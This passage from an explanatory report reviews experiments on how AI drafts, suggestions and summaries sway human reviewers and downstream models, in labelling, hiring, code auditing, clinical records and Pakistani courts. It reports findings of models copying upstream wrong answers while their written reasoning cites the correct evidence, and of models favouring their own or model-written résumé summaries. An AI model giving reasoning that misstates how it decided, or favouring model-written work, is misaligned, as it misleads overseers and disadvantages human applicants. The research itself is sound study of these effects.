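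Workers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort would predict. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). That difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors in their abstract, but the extra work did not make the checking worse overall.

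The requirement lowered both *d* and *f* in the earlier formula for review, meaning that reviewers corrected a smaller share of wrong drafts but also spoiled a smaller share of right ones. Missed errors had an unusually large effect on accuracy because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With a model that is nearly always right, the same changes in *d* and *f* would mean that requiring a correction did more good than harm, because reviewers would have many more right answers to spoil.

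How often workers caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors they could not spot without understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A reviewer is therefore most useful for catching mistakes that are visible on the page, which software could often catch too.

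A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy, and it made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Three examples may be too few to affect trust. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

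### When the answer key copies the model

Unlike the emissions tables, many labelling jobs have no right answers, and people may then defer to a model even more. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. Their main set was 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York during the pandemic, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

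Some workers labelled the excerpts unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when working unaided and 81–87% when shown the suggestions, depending on the format.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66–79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, workers felt more confident and believed they understood the community better, but their results on simple comprehension checks did not change.

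Schroeder and colleagues then used the two sets of human labels to grade GPT-4 by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. Both models' answers were the same in each comparison, and the scores rose because workers who had seen suggestions chose labels closer to the model's.

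Suppose a model labels 100 messages, and reviewers who haven't seen its labels agree with 60 of them. If the reviewers see the labels first and accept 20 of the 40 they would otherwise have rejected, the model's measured accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. If the reviewers would have labelled those 20 messages correctly on their own, a better model that labels them correctly will lose 20 percentage points for doing so. A team that uses the reviewers' final labels to choose between models may then reject the better one because it differs from its predecessor.

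The suggestions may have improved some labels, for example by reminding workers of labels they had overlooked. The unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either did with the unaided majority. But the rise in GPT-4's score is not evidence that the labels improved, because it would have risen whether the workers were learning from GPT-4 or merely copying it. To find out, researchers would need labels from well-trained people who had not seen the suggestions.

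High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that labels are reliable either. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Much of this higher agreement, which researchers usually treat as a sign of reliability, came from everyone seeing the same suggestion, as with the doctors who edited the same drafted replies in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

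A model's suggestions also affect the conclusions drawn about people. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, the same number as for the wish to get back to normal. A health department that relied on the second count might spend its money on publishing statistics.

Teams can avoid circular scores by having people label the test set without suggestions, even if they use pre-labelling for everything else. This form of human-first order costs more, so teams are tempted to skip it.

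### Summaries that change the emphasis

A summary can influence a decision without recommending anything. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had none. People who saw a summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

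*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a summary from that of the text it summarises. The researchers asked 278 people whether they would buy four products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants read the product description, then Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their verdict, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

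The researchers estimated that the summary moved people's opinion by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the reviews and 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, which suggests that the summary's smaller effect in second place wasn't simply due to people having less left to learn. When the two sources conflicted, the reviews moved people about 0.7 points further than the summary did. People also rated the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

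These readers could recover from a misleading summary because they also had to read the reviews during the experiment. Ordinary readers often read only the summary. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on the links below it.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California San Diego, reports that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the source text in 26% of cases and gave extra weight to its beginning in 10%. The models ranged from small open ones to Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all well behind today's leading models. According to the university's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people then read either product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they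 would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the reviews. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as "32% more likely".

Those 32 points come from examples the researchers chose for their extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so they shouldn't be applied to a quarter of all summaries. Figures in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, show that complete reversals, in either direction, occurred in only about 2–4% of product reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

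A change in sentiment isn't always a distortion. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by saying they are returning it. The researchers' classifier, itself a language model, rated the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. Someone deciding whether to buy the tablet might find the summary's emphasis fair.

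A misleading summary is harder to correct than a wrong recommendation. Wilson's participants had the résumés and Beck's had the emissions table, so both groups could check the AI's output against the evidence. If a summary leaves out the warfarin patient's dark stools, neither extra time nor writing down her own judgement before seeing the model's advice will help the doctor. She needs to open the original message, but nothing in the summary gives her a reason to. A caseworker using the asylum summarisation tool described in a later section has the same problem.

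None of these experiments tests the effect of omission alone. Wang and colleagues' altered summaries contained false statements, and the San Diego researchers selected for changes in tone. A cleaner test would compare two summaries containing only true statements, one with the decisive fact and one without it. Some readers would also have access to the source, so that researchers could count how many opened it.

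### Does the pair beat its better half?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. Results were better in tasks where people created something, such as a text, though few of the experiments tested such tasks.

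People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, but in the later medical trials by Everett and Goh, doctors who had a model's help also scored lower than the model alone.

The labelling experiments suggest one reason. To beat the model, a reviewer has to catch errors the model can't avoid, and Beck's workers were worst at catching errors that required understanding. Schroeder and colleagues' results also matter for anyone updating the meta-analysis. If the people who wrote an experiment's answer key had seen the model's output, the experiment will overstate the accuracy of both the model and anyone who follows it.

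The negative result doesn't mean that drafts harm the people who use them. Where a doctor has to sign every reply anyway, the relevant figure is how much better people do with drafts than without them.

### Online workers and professionals

How well online workers can stand in for professionals depends on the job. Companies hire people like Beck's participants to label data, and those participants had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on the same platform, so the results should carry over well to ordinary labelling work. They carry over less well to trained coders, who know a set of labels thoroughly and may have helped to write it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that such coders might reject more suggestions.

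*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) gives some idea of how experts behave. In the study, domain experts labelled clinical text with suggestions from a system that predates today's language models. Most accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 58%. Ten experts accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, as a label for a persistent cough. Beck's online workers missed a similar share of simple errors (18–23%), but the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

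For hiring, study participants are a weaker substitute for real workers. Wilson's participants knew nothing about the employer, would never meet the people they picked and faced no complaint if they discriminated. They also chose the plainly unqualified candidate in 15% of all rounds, which a recruiter would presumably do less often. Hiring experience made no measurable difference to how participants responded to the recommendations, but most of those who had it had only a little, so this is weak evidence about full-time recruiters.

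On the other hand, four minutes for five résumés is similar to real screening, and a recruiter who has used the same tool for a year may check it less than someone who sees it three times. But the recruiter would also see hundreds of recommendations and have a better chance of noticing a pattern. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters, but these will be hard to do with real applicants. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, calls access to real hiring data "almost impossible" because of privacy.

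## Experiments in which the next step is another program

In many workflows, the draft goes to a second program instead of a person. A clinic might have one model summarise the warfarin patient's message and another decide from the summary how soon she needs an appointment. Programs are easier to study than doctors in one respect, because researchers can run a model on the same case with and without the draft and compare the answers directly. Once a doctor has read a draft, researchers have to estimate what the doctor would have decided without it.

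### Handing a draft to a second model

Gong and colleagues used this method in September 2026 to study a simple handoff. An upstream model answered a question and passed its answer and reasoning to a second model, the receiver, which gave the final answer. The 750 questions came from five standard test sets. Most required the receiver to combine facts from a text, and one set required it to write database queries. The researchers showed or hid the upstream message, and separately gave or withheld the evidence needed to answer, such as the relevant passages or a description of the database.

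They defined the message's value as the receiver's accuracy with the message minus its accuracy without it. In theory, this should never be negative for a receiver that can ignore the message without penalty. When the receiver had no evidence, the message was very valuable. On one reading test, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 14% to 86%. When the receiver had the evidence, the average value was close to zero (−0.6 percentage points, confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3), because gains from correct messages and losses from incorrect ones nearly cancelled out.

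The researchers counted overrides among the cases that a receiver answered correctly from the evidence alone in at least two of three runs. Across five receivers, 297 of these 2,667 cases (11.1%) were overrides, meaning that the receiver gave a wrong answer after seeing the message. The rate was highest, at 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries, where the upstream model was wrong 61% of the time. It was lowest, at 1.5%, for GPT-4o-mini on a test where the upstream model was wrong 13% of the time.

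The 11.1%, like the pathologists' 7%, includes cases where the message was right. In one set of 200 questions, the upstream model was wrong on 100. GPT-4o-mini could have answered about 60 of those correctly on its own, but it followed the wrong answer on 23 of them, or roughly 38%.

In 77 of the 82 overrides the researchers examined (94%), the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the upstream model's message. If the messages had only confused the receivers, their errors would have been more varied. In another test, the researchers reversed the messages' conclusions but kept the cited evidence and the step-by-step format. Making a right conclusion wrong lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations of receiver and test set, and correcting a wrong conclusion raised it in all 11.

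The main upstream model, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, and the receivers are also behind today's leading models. When a stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrote the messages, receivers abandoned fewer correct answers because they saw fewer wrong messages, but they still abandoned some.

### Testing other explanations

Gong and colleagues changed the handoff in several ways to see what could explain the overrides.

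| Change to the handoff | Result |
|---|---|
| Call the message "unverified tool output", or remove its source | No detectable change in the override rate |
| Give the receiver an extra attempt without the message | Far fewer correct answers lost: 2 instead of 17 for GPT-4o-mini on database queries, and 0 instead of 9 for DeepSeek |
| Have the receiver answer before it sees the message | Right messages still helped, and wrong ones still did harm |
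| Ask the receiver to reason step by step | Overrides fell in two models and rose in two others, but chance could explain the changes |

The answer-first result resembles Pesapane's finding that radiologists gave up many correct ratings even after recording them. An explicit instruction to prioritize the evidence did not reduce overrides either.

The receiver's written reasoning was also a poor guide to whether it had used its evidence. The researchers examined 60 overrides by two of the stronger models and found that the receiver typically cited the relevant evidence, then gave the upstream model's wrong answer. Someone who checked only whether the receiver had consulted its sources would have missed the error. A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer, so these texts can't explain why the overrides happened.

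The source label made no difference here, but the tone of a message may matter more. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a test of ten models on 400 multiple-choice radiology questions. Adding a misleading statement in an expert's confident style lowered average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images, where guessing among four options would average 25%. The researchers wrote these statements into the questions, as a doctor with a mistaken hunch might, so the test did not involve a handoff between models.

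### When to withhold a draft

If wrong messages do harm, one remedy is to remove them before the receiver sees them. But this requires a way to detect them, because removing right messages also does harm. On the database queries, Gong and colleagues found that removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points on average, while removing a right one lowered it by 20.7 points. If *p* is the detector's precision (the share of flagged messages that really are wrong), removal breaks even when

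10.9*p* = 20.7(1 − *p*),

which gives a precision of about 66%. On a test where most upstream answers were right, removing a wrong message gained only 1.7 points and removing a right one cost 25.4, so the break-even precision was 94%.

The researchers tried Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. Its precision was 92% on the database queries but only 35% on the other test. When they hid the messages it flagged, accuracy rose from 40% to 46% on the queries and fell from 74.2% to 73.0% on the other test. The samples were small, but both changes were in the direction expected from the break-even figures. As with the traffic lights in Qazi's trial, a better upstream model makes the warnings less reliable.

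Some wrong messages are also worth keeping. In one test with Kimi K2.6 as the upstream model, its wrong messages raised accuracy by 19 points on questions the receiver couldn't answer alone, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on questions it could answer alone. When the wrong messages helped, the right answer usually appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, even though Kimi had drawn the wrong conclusion.

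The best results came from giving flagged questions to a different model that never saw the message. Accuracy on the database queries then reached 49%, although some of that gain may have come from using a more capable model.

### Graders that see an earlier score

Companies also use language models to grade other models' work. If a text fails and comes back after revision, its old score may still be in the grader's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score affects the new one.

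The researchers used 20 texts that GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but unexceptional, including summaries, code reviews and creative writing. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. The experiment had three conditions, all using the same texts. In the first, the grader saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, the prompt also said that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

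| Grader | Change in score with an earlier score shown | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

These changes are relative to the condition with no information about earlier attempts. The fall in score was statistically reliable for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and the two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. All 185,271 valid scores are for the same 20 texts, so the shifts could be quite different on other texts.

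Lowering the score may have been reasonable, since a genuine low score would be some evidence that a text was poor. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the earlier score was random, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw their number come from a wheel of fortune. But the two scores are no longer independent, so a team that treats them as separate opinions will commit correlation neglect, like the doctor who counts the same X-ray twice.

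The exact value of an earlier score may also matter less than the fact that it was a failing one. On one creative-writing task, the average score GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw an earlier score, and the drop was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher. All the earlier scores were failing ones, so the experiment didn't test whether a high earlier score would help a bad text pass.

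Kapetanovic and colleagues then used real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled 441 samples, and an older classifier had got about half of them right. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to label the samples again. Of the 222 that the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% correctly when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did. Showing the classifier's label therefore reduced corrections by 48%, or about 10 for every 100 samples the classifier had got wrong.

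For the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without seeing any earlier label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%). Because every label shown was wrong, this rate is better compared with the 38% in Gong's set of 100 wrong messages than with Gong's 11.1%. A bare label may well have less influence than an answer with reasons attached, though the two experiments also used different tasks and receivers.

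Simple warnings were unreliable. On one summary, seeing an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores and 0.63 with an instruction to reason step by step. The warning raised GPT-4.1's scores overall, so its average with the earlier score in view rose from 3.82 to 4.04, just enough to pass. On the messaging data, the warning removed the net loss in accuracy from wrong labels, but GPT-4.1 still switched 7 of 163 correct answers to the wrong label, and old labels still blocked corrections. Where the workflow allows it, deleting the old score from the prompt is safer.

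### Influence along a chain

Hsu, Ku and Chen (October 2026) found in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* that a draft's influence faded along a chain of models. They asked chains of three models whether each of 32 Taiwanese officials should lose office in the 2025 recall votes. The chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in various orders, sometimes with the same model in all three positions. Every model read the same background evidence and passed its stance, confidence and written reason to the next.

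In some runs, the first model also read ten real social-media comments, eight of them in favour of recall. On a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for it), the comments moved the first model by 0.171 towards recall, compared with a chain in which no model saw them. The shift was 0.105 in the second model and 0.078 in the third, 54% smaller than in the first.

This result may not be more reassuring than Gong's, because the experiments measured different things. Gong and colleagues counted complete changes of answer after one handoff, on questions with a right answer. Hsu and colleagues averaged small movements in opinion over two handoffs, and an average can fall even if many receivers copy what they are given. In 366 of 576 handoffs, a model received a stance that differed from the one it reached from the evidence alone, and it kept the received stance in 58% of those cases. On average,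 receivers moved only about a quarter of the way back to their own reading of the evidence.

The recall question also has no agreed right answer, so the fading isn't evidence that the chain corrected an error. If the first model had raised an important point that the others missed, that point might have faded too.

Most of the remaining influence came from the written reasons. A separate comparison measured how far the later models' stances were from those they took when given only the evidence. The average distance was 0.097 when they received the full message, 0.067 when they received only the reason, and 0.021 when they received only the stance and confidence. Only about 5% of the first model's reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so an auditor who searched the messages for those claims would usually find nothing. Later models were also more likely to repeat the previous model's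 stance when both were the same model (76%) than when they were different models (53%).

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports another chain experiment, which is harder to interpret. Up to three models revised answers about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Over three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27, while factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%. However, the averages for each model match those for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went third. The score may have improved because Llama 3 makes fewer unsupported claims, whether or not it has a draft to revise.

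### Reassuring notes about code

A model may treat a wrong draft differently depending on whether the draft is reassuring or alarming. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in code, using notes from a static analyser, a conventional program that inspects code without running it. They used pairs of functions (short units of code), one with a flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it.

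The researchers added false claims to some of the notes, either that a flawed function had the necessary safety check or that a fixed function was missing it. A model could disprove either claim by reading the code.

DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. The researchers later tested seven newer models, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. They helped the DeepSeek model, which correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes. An alarm apparently led it to look at the relevant line, where it found the check.

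The model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could have disproved most of the false assurances it left undisputed, but it hadn't checked them. Assurances may still be somewhat harder to disprove, since the model must show that a check appears nowhere on the relevant path, while one counterexample is enough to dismiss an alarm.

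The mammogram readers in Taib's experiment had a similar problem with cancers that the software left unmarked. If the pattern extends to patient messages, a receiving model would be more likely to catch a wrong "urgent" label than a wrong "routine" label, which is more dangerous.

Liu and Gao's most successful remedy was to check the notes in a separate step and then show the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66%. Accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus rose from 78% to 84%, but this could be due to chance. The extra step doubles the number of model calls.

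They had earlier found a simpler fix, presenting each assurance as a claim to verify. It raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose it, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A prompt that works on one set of examples may therefore do little on others, so the warning that worked on Kapetanovic's messaging data may not work elsewhere either. Showing the DeepSeek models every true note improved their accuracy by only about 2 points, so they had little to gain from the notes.

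### Résumés written and screened by the same model

A draft's style can also influence a program, even if the draft contains no error and recommends nothing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written before language models were common and had models write a new summary for the top of each one, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one.

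The larger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, chose their own summaries far more often than human ones. After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, their self-preference (the probability of choosing their own summary minus that of choosing the human one) was 67–82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

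Such an adjustment can't account for everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. Three models, including GPT-4o, tended to choose their own summaries even when these raters preferred the human-written ones.

However, "self-preference" may be too narrow a name. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 showed little preference for its own summaries over other models'. The graders may partly be responding to a style that many models share, in which case an applicant could benefit from using any capable model. To test this, researchers would need to have each model compare human-written summaries with another model's.

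Xu and colleagues also simulated the effect on shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each with a human-written and a model-written résumé, and the screening model chose four of the ten résumés. Model-written résumés were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If 60% is a relative increase, the average shortlist in that occupation had about 2.5 model-written résumés and 1.5 human-written ones. But Xu and colleagues also use "more likely" for gaps in percentage points. If 60% is a percentage-point gap in the chance of making the shortlist, the split would be 3.5 to 0.5.

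The size of the effect on actual hiring is uncertain, because real applicants differ in their qualifications and use various models, and a recruiter might review the software's choices. But a recruiter who reviews only the shortlist can't notice a good applicant whom the software rejected.

Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the summary reduced the gap from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote among each large model and two very small ones reduced the gap to between 23 and 30 points. The smallest model may have had no preference because it could hardly tell good summaries from bad ones, so the vote may reduce the bias partly by making the choice more random.

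### Records that models write and other programs read

Hospitals use software to estimate patients' risks and assign billing codes, and some of these programs read doctors' notes. If language models write more of the notes, the programs' output could change even though nobody has altered the programs.

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, tested whether rewritten clinical notes keep the information that later programs need. They had three small language models rewrite notes from a large collection of hospital records. They then trained conventional classifiers, which assign each record to one or more categories, on either the original or the rewritten notes. Classifiers trained on the rewritten notes predicted deaths in hospital, readmissions and the payment group for a patient's stay about as well as those trained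 on the originals. They were worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes, scoring 4–10% lower on a combined measure of accuracy.

This probably happened because the rewritten notes left out details. In a small check, notes rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B kept about 59% of the facts in the originals, and only 31% when the notes were long. Rewriting the notes in short pieces preserved more facts but also introduced more false statements. Larger current models would probably lose fewer facts.

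This experiment measured only the loss of information, because the researchers tested each classifier on the same kind of notes it was trained on. A hospital's existing risk score was probably trained on notes that people wrote, so it could become less accurate when the style changes, even if the notes keep every fact. As a precedent, a 2022 study found that repetitive text in human-written notes made conventional prediction models less accurate.

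Errors can also pass from one model to the next through the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, altered 300 old hospital records and asked other language models to summarise each patient's stay. In one experiment, they inserted model-written summaries of the earlier notes. When these summaries made up half the record, the final summaries scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied human text. Rephrasing the copied notes had no detectable effect, so the cause was the content of the inserted summaries, not their wording.

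In another experiment, the researchers added a possible diagnosis that the record did not support. The main reader, Google's Gemma 4 26B, carried it into the final summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The tool nearly always described the diagnosis as possible, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem. A doctor who reviewed 24 cases considered only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those reached the final summary, and the doctor thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

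These effects were measured on altered records, and they don't establish how often live systems make such mistakes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 pairs of drafted and final note sections. A model had drafted the notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The drafts often used everyday phrases, and doctors replaced some of them with clinical terms. The effect of such a change in vocabulary is still a conjecture.

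Suppose a program checks for signs of bleeding by searching notes for "melena", the clinical term for the warfarin patient's dark stools. If the draft says "dark stools" and the doctor signs it without changing the phrase, the program will miss the symptom even though the note is accurate. Cho and colleagues measured doctors' edits, not the output of any such program. A hospital could test the conjecture by running its own risk score on the drafted and final versions of the same notes and counting the patients whose scores change.

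## Evidence from working clinics, hospitals and courts

Language models also draft text for consultations with real patients and for binding court judgments. Researchers have run large randomised trials in Chinese hospitals and Pakistani courts. Most other field studies observe clinicians who decide for themselves when to use a draft. These studies all measured time or output fairly well, but none recorded what people did when a draft was wrong.

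### A chatbot that interviews patients

PreA (short for "pre-assessment") is a chatbot that patients use on a phone before they see a specialist. It questions the patient, then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. It runs on a small OpenAI model from the GPT-4 generation.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of the chatbot, PreA, at two hospitals in western China in early 2025. One group of patients used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it. For the third group, specialists received a sheet that gave only the patient's age and sex. The final analysis covered 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields.

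Patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, and specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, enough to read roughly 60 words at an ordinary pace. Consultations then averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Help from staff made no detectable difference. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5). Specialists rated the reports as much more helpful than sheets giving only the patient's age and sex, but those sheets were a weak comparison.

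The researchers had also planned a test for copying. They took 876 of the specialists' notes, 576 of them about patients who had used PreA, and trained a classifier on two-thirds of the notes to tell the two groups apart. On the remaining notes, its F1 score was 0.57 (P = 0.81), about what tossing a coin for each note would give, because about two-thirds of the notes concerned PreA patients. The researchers also detected no difference between the groups in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments.

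If most specialists had pasted PreA's text into their notes, the classifier would probably have picked up its style, so the result is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers deliberately showed the report on the patient's phone so that specialists couldn't paste it into the hospital's records. Copying is easier for a doctor whose record system displays the draft beside the reply box.

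The test could also miss a change of diagnosis. Suppose PreA suggests acid reflux, and a specialist who would otherwise have diagnosed gastritis writes "reflux" instead. Both diagnoses are common in notes about patients who never used PreA, so the note wouldn't show that the diagnosis had changed. A classifier learns differences that recur across many notes, whereas a changed diagnosis looks different for each patient. Counting diagnoses wouldn't reveal the change either, because the specialist still wrote one. The researchers call their result compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt PreA's content, which is reasonable for the wording of the notes but too strong for the diagnoses.

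The reports may have influenced specialists. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. When specialists recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the report at least 92% of the time. However, the researchers counted a match with any accepted possibility on PreA's list as agreement, and two competent readers of the same case should usually agree even without seeing each other's conclusions.

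The hidden suggestions in Cusacovich and colleagues' Madrid study offer a way to separate a suggestion's influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway. If PreA had interviewed every patient, the PreA researchers could have withheld some reports at random and counted how often specialists agreed with reports they had never seen.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

JudgeGPT is an assistant for Pakistani judges, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested it with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, from 118 district courts.

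| Group | Judges | Logins per judge, compared with no access | Prompts per judge, compared with no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in its use | 1,197 | +56 | +212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | +10 | +25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Access without specific training therefore led to little use. In a follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without access to JudgeGPT said they still used a generative AI system in their judicial work at least once a week. The figure was about 13 percentage points higher among judges who had JudgeGPT and the training, so the trial compares heavier use of AI with lighter use.

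Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and training in the first wave, in March 2024. They estimate that a district where 20% of judges had received them resolved about 1,848 more cases that year than it would have if none had. This is 6.3% of the average district's 29,200 cases.

The effect is surprisingly large given how little the judges used the model. If the extra cases all came from that fifth of the judges, each of them resolved about 32% more cases. But in the 40 weeks after getting access, the average trained judge sent only a little over 200 prompts. That is roughly one prompt for every five cases, since judges in the trial decided about 115 cases a month.

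One possible reason is that another wave of judges received JudgeGPT in the autumn of 2024, and the measure leaves them out. The share also depends on how many judges in a district signed up, which was not random, and districts with many keen judges may have been improving anyway. The comparison doesn't use the control group, because that group's course began in 2025. Some gain is plausible, since the districts had followed similar trends before 2024 and the increase held up in many statistical checks, but its size is much less certain.

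### How the trial measured the quality of judgments

Resolving more cases would not be worthwhile if the decisions got worse. To check the quality of decisions, Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The appeal rate fell by less than 1% in districts where a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and training, and this fall may be due to chance.

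An appeal shows that a litigant objected and had the means to pursue the objection. About 98% of resolved cases drew no appeal, so this measure would miss any mistakes in them, including invented citations like those that have led courts elsewhere to withdraw orders. The figures also cover only appeals within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence of error, but they may take years.

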